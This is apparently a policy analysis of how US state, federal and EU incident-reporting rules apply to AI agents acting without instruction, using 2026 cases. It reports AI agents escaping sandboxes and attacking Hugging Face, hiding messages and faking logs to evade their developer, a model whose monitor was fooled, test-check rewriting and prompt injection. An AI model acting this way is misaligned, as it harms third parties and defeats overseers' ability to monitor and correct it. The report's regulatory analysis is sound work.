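The federal definition covers an action only if it is uninstructed and breaks the operator's limits, which is close to requiring that it also be unauthorized. The action does not have to be unexpected or unexplained.

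### Six cases

The table applies the four tests to two real events and four simple scenarios. In the prompt injection case, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to send out private files. In the test-score case, a developer tells an agent to write a program that passes a set of checks, and the agent rewrites the checks instead, without leaving its sandbox. In the deletion case, a user tells an agent to clear out old project files, and it deletes the only copy of something the user still needs. In the last case, a main agent orders a sub-agent to open records that the operator has put off limits to both.

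| Case | Uninstructed? | Unauthorized? | Unexpected? | Unexplained? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg purchase | Yes | Yes: no confirmation | Unclear: OpenAI knew of occasional lapses | Yes, when OpenAI replied to the user | Yes, if $31.43 is significant |
| Visa forms | Yes | Yes, by implication | Probably | Partly | Yes, if significant |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | No: a known type of attack | No, once someone finds the text | No |
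| Test score gamed in the sandbox | Unclear | Depends on the rules of the exercise | No | Usually not | Unclear |
| Files deleted under an ambiguous order | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, to the user | No: the wording explains it | Unclear |
| Sub-agent directed by another agent | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Partly | Probably, if significant |

Apart from its size, the egg purchase fits the definition well, since the agencies list unauthorized financial transactions among their examples. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look "a lot like" a control incident. Their cause is only partly known. The agent needed another form because the practice form failed to load, but that doesn't explain why it treated a live government website as an acceptable substitute.

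The test-score case is difficult because the developer did order the agent to pass the checks. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system satisfies the literal goal in a way its designers did not want. Raunak and Cihon listed this behavior as a malfunction, but their working definition would not have counted it as an incident unless it caused harm. Under the October definition, rewriting the checks could break an implicit policy against cheating. If every such case counted, developers would repeatedly have to report a familiar training problem, so the word "significant" has to exclude most of them. The case for reporting is stronger if the agent tampers with records that people rely on to supervise it, because the definition expressly protects human oversight.

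In the deletion case, the answer depends on whether the user ordered the action or only a result. The user told the agent to delete files and the agent chose the wrong ones, which looks more like a badly executed instruction than an uninstructed action. A case described by TechRadar is closer to an uninstructed action. A man asked an agent to move him to the top of the waitlist for a gym class. The agent removed the person ahead of him, then told him that it could not add them back. He had asked for the result but had not told the agent to remove anyone. The removal was probably uninstructed under the federal definition, which depends on whether the operator directed the agent "to take the action". It is less clear whether the removal broke a limit, because he had not set one and the booking system allowed the change.

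The sub-agent's order came from another agent, which is neither the operator nor, ordinarily, an adversarial source. It is more sensible to treat the main agent and its sub-agents as one system than to read the definition literally, which would make everything a sub-agent does uninstructed, including routine work. This reading fits the guidance, under which an agent system may contain several sub-agents. The action was therefore uninstructed, because the operator did not direct the system as a whole to open the records. If an order from the main agent counted as an order from the operator, the definition would not cover any forbidden step that the main agent delegated.

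Treating the agents as one system does not help when they belong to different companies. If one company's shopping agent persuades another company's sales agent to reveal customer records, someone has to decide whether the shopping agent was an adversarial source, even though no person intended an attack.

Ordinary users raise a similar problem. Suppose a customer innocently asks a shop's agent for a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and the agent pays it. If the shop alone is the operator, the payment is uninstructed under the definition, even though the customer asked for it. The guidance's list of definitions does not include "operator", so a law that borrowed the wording would need to define it.

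### The case for reporting only unexplained actions

A legislature could narrow the trigger further and require a report only when the company cannot explain what its agent did.

The main reason to do so is that a known cause shows how far a problem extends. If an agent reached the internet because of one wrong network setting, the developer can correct it and check its other test environments for the same mistake. If nobody knows why the agent acted as it did, the same thing could happen wherever the model is used, including at companies that have never heard of the problem. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that existing frameworks for incident response do not adequately address "unobservable decision rationales". It warns that organizations may then not know how far an incident reaches and could therefore suspend more systems than necessary.

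The condition would also exclude repeated reports of known faults. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises to provoke similar behavior. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models were in about 30%. Many of those runs might meet the federal definition, since the agents went outside the stated scope of their task. But Anthropic had designed the exercise to study a behavior it already knew about, so an authority would learn little from repeated reports of it.

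### The case against

Requiring that an action be unexplained works badly with a reporting deadline, because a company usually learns the cause of an incident only after investigating it. On the day of discovery, nearly every uninstructed action is unexplained, so the condition would exclude almost nothing. If the company may investigate first, the authority could wait weeks to hear about an event that needed a quick response.

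A hasty explanation could also end the duty to report. Anthropic published its first account of its cybersecurity incidents six days after finding them, and attributed them mainly to an operational failure. If the law had covered only unexplained actions, the company could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report. It withdrew that explanation in September, and even then it had not found a single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. Anthropic published both accounts voluntarily, but under such a law, a company that stopped at the first would have had no legal reason to look further.

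The July explanation relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic later conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements. Its experiments on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public registry, give several reasons for caution:

- During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.
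- Anthropic paused the record of the incident at various points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read.
- When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

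Anthropic also changed the evidence shown to the model just before it committed to the upload. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief therefore does not seem to explain its behavior, as the July account had claimed it did. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would also have missed the incident because it accepted the same reasoning that the environment was simulated.

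These results come mainly from one incident. Anthropic used AI models to classify many of the answers, and small changes in a question's wording changed the responses. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer methods, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting those two kinds of evidence. A model's account of itself is useful evidence but too weak to excuse a company from a duty to report.

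There is also no agreed point at which an action counts as explained. The open internet connection explains how Anthropic's models reached real companies, but not why one model stopped when it realized its target was real while another continued. A company could offer the first explanation and a regulator could demand the second, and both would be using the word "explanation" correctly. The regulator would also struggle to check the company's answer, since the company holds the records and the model.

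### Explanation as a second step

A rule could require a report regardless of the cause, and use the cause to decide what the company must do next. The company would report any significant uninstructed action that broke a limit, and mark the cause as unknown, suspected or established. If the cause was not established, the company would have to file a follow-up report. Wei and Heim's suggestion of a phased duty, with a short notice first and findings later, would suit this rule well.

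In Anthropic's case, the first notice could have described what the models did and which systems they entered. The company could have reported its July explanation as a suspected cause, then replaced it with the September findings. This would require the company to send a follow-up both when it first finds an explanation and when that explanation changes. Otherwise the authority could rely on an account that the company no longer believes.

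Another version would make unexplained events more urgent, for instance by shortening the reporting deadline. This has some of the same problems as putting "unexplained" in the trigger. Almost every event would start on the shorter deadline, and companies would gain time by settling on an explanation early. It makes more sense to add urgency after the first notice. If the cause is still unknown after a few weeks, the authority could require more frequent updates or ask the company to pause the type of test that produced the behavior. The company should also have evidence beyond the model's own account before it marks a cause as established.

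Known faults could still produce many reports. Once a company has given the authority good evidence of a cause, the rule could let the company group later events of the same type into a periodic summary, unless one of them is much more severe. The summary would need to include the number of events and their dates. Twenty incomplete visa applications would then appear as one recurring problem, and the authority could see that it had first appeared in May and returned in August.

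## Why did California's law not require a report of the Hugging Face breach?

The duty to report under California's law does not depend on whether anyone directed an AI system's action or can explain it. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on the scale of a disaster. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach injured nobody, so only the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developers, could have applied. A state official said the breach fell short of the threshold, but evidence published afterward makes that conclusion debatable.

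The duty to report applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also covers unreleased models. A report has to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the breach was not exempt just because it began inside OpenAI.

### Three categories that require death, injury or disaster

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the law's definitions. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

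- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds);
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

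A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

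The agents' behavior matches the conduct in this definition, because they carried out a cyberattack that no human was supervising and evaded OpenAI's control. But the breach killed or injured nobody, and no account of it suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The loss-of-control category excludes the breach for the same reason. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The breach would probably meet any ordinary definition, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

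The injury requirement works especially badly for stolen weights. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested reporting rules against a range of scenarios and found that a developer may see the theft but not the harm that follows, because the harm occurs outside its systems. If a foreign government stole a company's most capable model, the company would have no duty to report the theft under this category until someone was hurt or killed, and it might never learn of the injury or death.

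### The deception category

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Its three main conditions are that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and that the manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the breach might meet some of the conditions but doubted that it met all three.

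They noted that the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could suggest deception. But the agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task, and public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence made the case for deception much stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

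Faking a log deceives anyone who relies on it. But a developer could object that the law covers deception used "to subvert" its controls, which seems to require a purpose, and that nobody can be sure what a model's purpose was. The objection would be weaker if regulators judged purpose by what the deception was likely to achieve.

The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers only tests meant to provoke the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The exclusion also appears only in the deception category, so a developer would have to report it if an agent killed someone during a hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation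 that OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. They argued that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in losses.

One can reasonably argue that the law did require a report. It lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. If hundreds of agents can coordinate and falsify the records their developer uses to monitor them, the developer has less chance of stopping a more destructive attack. That is some evidence of increased risk, even though this attack did limited damage. But the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. "Increased" could mean higher than the developer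 had believed, higher than for earlier models, or higher than before the incident, and each comparison could produce a different answer.

OpenAI could therefore have defended either reporting the breach or not reporting it, and the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena object to this arrangement more than to any single condition. Establishing deception or increased risk usually takes an investigation, and the purpose of a report is to give the government information it does not yet have. A law should not make a company settle those questions before it has a duty to report.

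### What state officials and the bill's author said

The state's position is that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the reports, said this at a legislative hearing on August 10 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). METR and Redwood Research did not publish their review of the agents' behavior until late August, so Snow's statement could not have taken it into account.

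An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the state never meant the law to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is sensible when an AI company is the victim of a break-in, but here OpenAI's own agents were the intruders. The federal guidance on control incidents, published two months later, separates these two situations. SB 53 covers a break-in by a developer's own agents only if someone is hurt or the model deceives its developer.

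Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the breach.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. By September, Wiener was calling that veto a mistake, and he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that SB 1047's mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Audits would also make the government less dependent on what a company chooses to reveal.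 METR and Redwood Research could examine the breach only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

### How the harm requirement entered the bill

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft, written two months before the bill passed, required developers to report unauthorized access to model weights whether or not it caused harm, and loss of control if it caused financial loss or property damage. The draft's deception category did not mention catastrophic risk.

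| Category | Bill in July 2025 | Final law | Would the July wording have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | No harm required | Death or bodily injury | Only if the agents had reached a covered model's weights |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
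| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Probably |
| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, plus materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, given the faked logs |

The July wording set no minimum amount of damage for loss of control, so the theft of private data and code, or the cost of cleaning up the intrusion, could have been enough.

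Lawmakers lowered the casualty threshold for a disaster from 100 to just over 50. But they also removed a phrase that had let the losses come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. Losses from many small events with a common cause are no longer counted together, even if they total more than $1 billion.

The changes came in amendments dated September 5, 2025. The committee's September analysis lists them and gives a general reason for them all, "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

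The committee heard the amended bill on September 11. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said the amendments followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode AI said they resulted from negotiations to address "good faith concerns". Wiener went through many of the changes one by one but did not mention the new harm requirement. No committee member asked about it, and the bill passed 12 to 1.

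The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to parts of the amended bill. In a letter quoted in the floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), they complained that a company might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for a report, called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. These complaints suggest one argument for a harm requirement. A company that can be fined for not reporting needs a trigger it can recognize, and an injury is easier to recognize than a loss of control. But that argument cannot justify the change to the deception category, where the new condition about catastrophic risk made the trigger harder to apply.

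Some descriptions of the bill were broader than its text. A press release on the California State Senate website gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and omits the requirement of death or injury. According to the September analysis, reporting was meant to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. Under the final wording, only reports in the deception category can reliably do that, although a report of a smaller injury from loss of control might also warn of a larger one.

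Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope, praising it for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". When the bill passed, an agent escaping from a test and attacking another company was still close to hypothetical. Now that this has happened, the same principle supports adding such events to the law. Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide trigger is also proportionate when a report requires so little work, and that lawmakers could reserve narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

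### Deadlines and the handling of reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's September analysis, the ordinary report to OES would still be due within 15 days. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

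If the law had required a report, the deadline would have made little difference. Counted from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the deadline would have been August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

The law also requires little information in a report. Its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what an authority would have wanted to know about the breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A company could omit all of that and still file a complete report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state AI laws do not specify what investigation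 must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

OES must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also submit reports, which OES may review. OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The law does not list organizations harmed by an AI system among the recipients, so a report to OES would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker.

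Every year, OES must publish an anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under OES's reading of the law, the Hugging Face breach does not belong in that summary. If the summary lists few incidents or none, readers will not be able to tell whether little went wrong, most events fell below the threshold, or companies failed to report.

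OES may learn of harmless events in two other ways. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A breach that began in an internal test could affect such an assessment, although the law does not require the summary to describe particular events. The law also protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report such a danger to OES. That leaves the warning to individual employees, who risk more than the company would by giving it.

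### Changing the trigger in California

In response to criticism of the law, Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's procedure for updates covers the definitions that determine which companies it applies to, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to make any changes.

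SB 53 gives OES one rulemaking power that might affect the trigger. OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document, and would violate California law if it failed to meet that document's standards. In principle, OES could designate the October guidance on control incidents, which would make voluntary advice binding on any developer that chose it. It is doubtful that the guidance would qualify, because it lets each organization set its own criteria for severity. Developers would also have little reason to choose it, since their reporting duty would become broader.

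A real change would therefore probably need new legislation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026). The company said it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", but one expert thought stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors (Fortune, 2026). Both could be true. The motive matters less than the wording of any amendment, because a stricter law could add duties for developers without changing which incidents they must report.

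In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice. The title refers to the theory behind the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a critical first step whose effect depends on early choices, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents" and strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems. The group behind the study knows the law well but has ties to organizations the law affects. One writer now works at OES and another at Anthropic,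 and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Arnold and Llerena, so all three states have the same gap.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days, and the duty can arise once the developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred. This lower standard of proof would not have brought the Hugging Face breach into the categories that require injury or disaster, because nobody had reason to believe that either had happened. It could have mattered for deception, because a developer that found falsified logs would not need to prove that its agents had deceived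 it before the duty applied. The developer would still need reason to believe that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's law also provides for rulemaking, which could settle some of these arguments in advance. A rule might specify that falsifying activity logs or hiding messages from the developer is a deceptive technique. It might also treat certain events, such as an agent escaping a test and then attacking another organization, as evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Under such rules, New York could require a report of a breach like Hugging Face's even if the agents took nothing of value. The messages on the German wiki might qualify too, since the agents discussed how to avoid OpenAI's notice, although the state would find it harder to link them to a catastrophe.

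Rulemaking is less likely to extend reporting to uninstructed acts that involve no deception. An agency can interpret a statute's terms, but it normally cannot remove a condition that the legislature wrote, and a company could challenge a rule that removed one. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cybersecurity cases, and filing visa applications on a live government website does not in itself deceive the developer. New York's legislature would probably have to change the definition or create a separate duty to require reports of such cases.

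## Do the European Union's rules catch uninstructed behavior that harms nobody?

The European Union's AI Act makes companies report "serious incidents", which it defines as involving one of four kinds of harm, so uninstructed behavior that harms nobody mostly falls outside the definition. The likely exception is a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers have five days to report under a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's item on these breaches doesn't mention injury or damage. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said fell below their state's threshold.

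### Two reporting duties

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, which are classified mainly by their purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it occurred. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, the provider has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or broke EU law across several countries. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours.

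Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must do so "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

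Only the Article 55 duty applies today. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Hennis's *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026). The postponement does not affect general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The rules for those models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

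Even when the Article 73 duty takes effect, it will probably miss most events like those of 2026. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and an agent taking a hacking test or doing web research is doing neither.

### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of four harms:

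- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The draft guidance is the Commission's most detailed interpretation of this definition. It covers high-risk systems, so it does not bind developers of general-purpose models. It also does not seem to be final, since the Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, still lists both documents as drafts.

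The draft sets a high threshold for harm. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys essential records that nobody can restore. When Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records from a real company's database during a test, the deletion would have counted as serious property damage only if it had left the database unusable.

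A breach of fundamental rights is the easiest of the four to imagine without an injury. The Act does not require this breach to be "serious". One of the Commission's examples is a tool that infers people's genetic risks from their pharmacy purchases without consent, and an agent that read private records could do something similar. But the Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", and one involving a few hundred rows of data might not qualify.

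Hennis checked the German wiki case against all four harms and found that only harm to property was arguable. He thought agents posting on a dormant site fell far short of serious harm to property, but noted that this was his inference and that no regulator had ruled on it. The visa applications and the false homicide tip would be even harder to fit into the four categories.

The Commission defends the high bar as a way to spare authorities reports of incidents that need no action from them. BSA (2025), a software trade association, likewise urged the Commission to focus reporting on "genuinely serious harms". This concern is sensible for high-risk systems, since thousands of employers and banks may use them. It is weaker for the most advanced models, because few companies make them. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would fall on only five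 to 15 providers.

The words "directly or indirectly" allow for a longer chain of causes, but the chain must still end in harm. In the draft, a system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. One example is software that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, an agent that leaked a hospital's passwords would have indirectly caused a serious incident if a criminal later used them and a patient died. If nobody used the passwords, the same leak would not have caused a serious incident.

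### Is an agent that exceeds its task malfunctioning?

An agent can exceed its task while all its software works as designed. OpenAI's agents were as persistent and as skilled at finding security flaws as they were supposed to be. One could say that nothing malfunctioned, even though the agents used those abilities on the wrong target.

Under the Commission's draft, a system malfunctions if any of its functions does not perform "as intended", or if it falls short of the performance that its provider stated in the technical documentation. OpenAI plainly did not intend the agents to break into Hugging Face, so the break-in would count as a malfunction under the first test. The second test is easier to avoid, because a provider that warned in its documentation that a model sometimes ignores the scope of its task could argue that the model had performed as described.

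Whether uninstructed behavior counts as a malfunction rarely decides whether a company must report it, because the definition also covers an "incident". The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples, and advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions. An uninstructed action would usually qualify as at least one of them, but harmless behavior does not meet the second half of the definition, which requires harm.

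Another passage in the draft could exclude more cases. It treats a system as the cause of an incident only when the system is used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents that result from users' own unexpected errors. If the same reading applied to general-purpose models, a company could blame a case like Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents on the people who had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic's later finding that its models had acted recklessly would weaken that argument.

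### What signatories of the Code of Practice must report

For general-purpose models, the details are in a Code of Practice. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, but they can also choose another way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online. Commitment 9 of the chapter covers serious incidents.

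Signatories promise to track, document and report relevant information "along the entire model lifecycle", which in this chapter includes development before release. They must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own logs. They must also tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents. Tracking starts early because, according to the chapter, evidence is scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

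The deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Event | Deadline | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Harm |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | 5 days | Mostly behavior |
| Death | 10 days | Harm |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Harm |
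| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | A legal violation, with or without injury |

In each case the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report if it can "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the event, so it does not need proof. This resembles New York's standard of reasonable belief, but the suspicion in the European text concerns the causal link. A developer that suspects its agent caused a known breach must report. The text is less clear about a developer that knows what its agent did but only suspects that a breach followed.

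OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Counting from that day, Commitment 9 would have required a report by July 25. If California's law had applied, its deadline would have been ten days later.

### Cybersecurity breaches and models that copy themselves

The five-day category is the closest the European rules come to a behavior-based trigger. It includes "(self-)exfiltration", which the chapter defines as access to or transfer of a model's weights or associated assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. Read literally, this definition would cover a model that got its weights out of secure storage, even if the copy never left the company and nobody ran it. California's law requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

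The category might also cover an agent that breaks into another company's system and leaves without taking anything. One of Anthropic's research models broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. That was an attack, but to qualify, the breach must also be "serious", and the chapter does not define that word for this purpose. The chapter also does not require the breached system to belong to someone else, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software service might have qualified before they reached Hugging Face.

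A developer could object that a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four harms. Under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. On this view, the five-day deadline applies only when a breach has also caused one of the four harms, and the code only shortens the reporting time.

The objection has some force, but it would leave the reference to self-exfiltration with little purpose, because a model that copies its own weights harms no one at that moment. The danger lies in what the copy might do later. Under the code, signatories must also interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and it refers model developers to Commitment 9 and separate guidelines. The better reading is that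 a serious breach is reportable by itself, although a company that wanted to stay silent would have an argument for doing so.

Outside cybersecurity, the code mainly requires developers to assess a model's behavior. They must consider the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also consider tendencies such as "lawlessness", resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other models. The agents on the German wiki colluded in this way, but the reporting list doesn't mention collusion.

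The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not require a report, but a report on a serious incident must include data on any near misses the company can reasonably connect to it. A near miss can also require the company to reassess its safety framework, and if the company then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office might therefore learn that something had gone wrong, but the company would not have to describe the event as it would in an incident report.

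*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's law with the AI Act that found the same gap. The comparison also found no way to add together related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Commitment 9 lets a company combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but it does not make a group of minor incidents count as a serious one.

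### What a report contains

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow Commitment 9. The first report must give:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the resulting harm and who suffered it;
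- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's part in the incident;
- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can submit a root cause analysis later, along with any connected pattern from its monitoring, including near misses. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. While the incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

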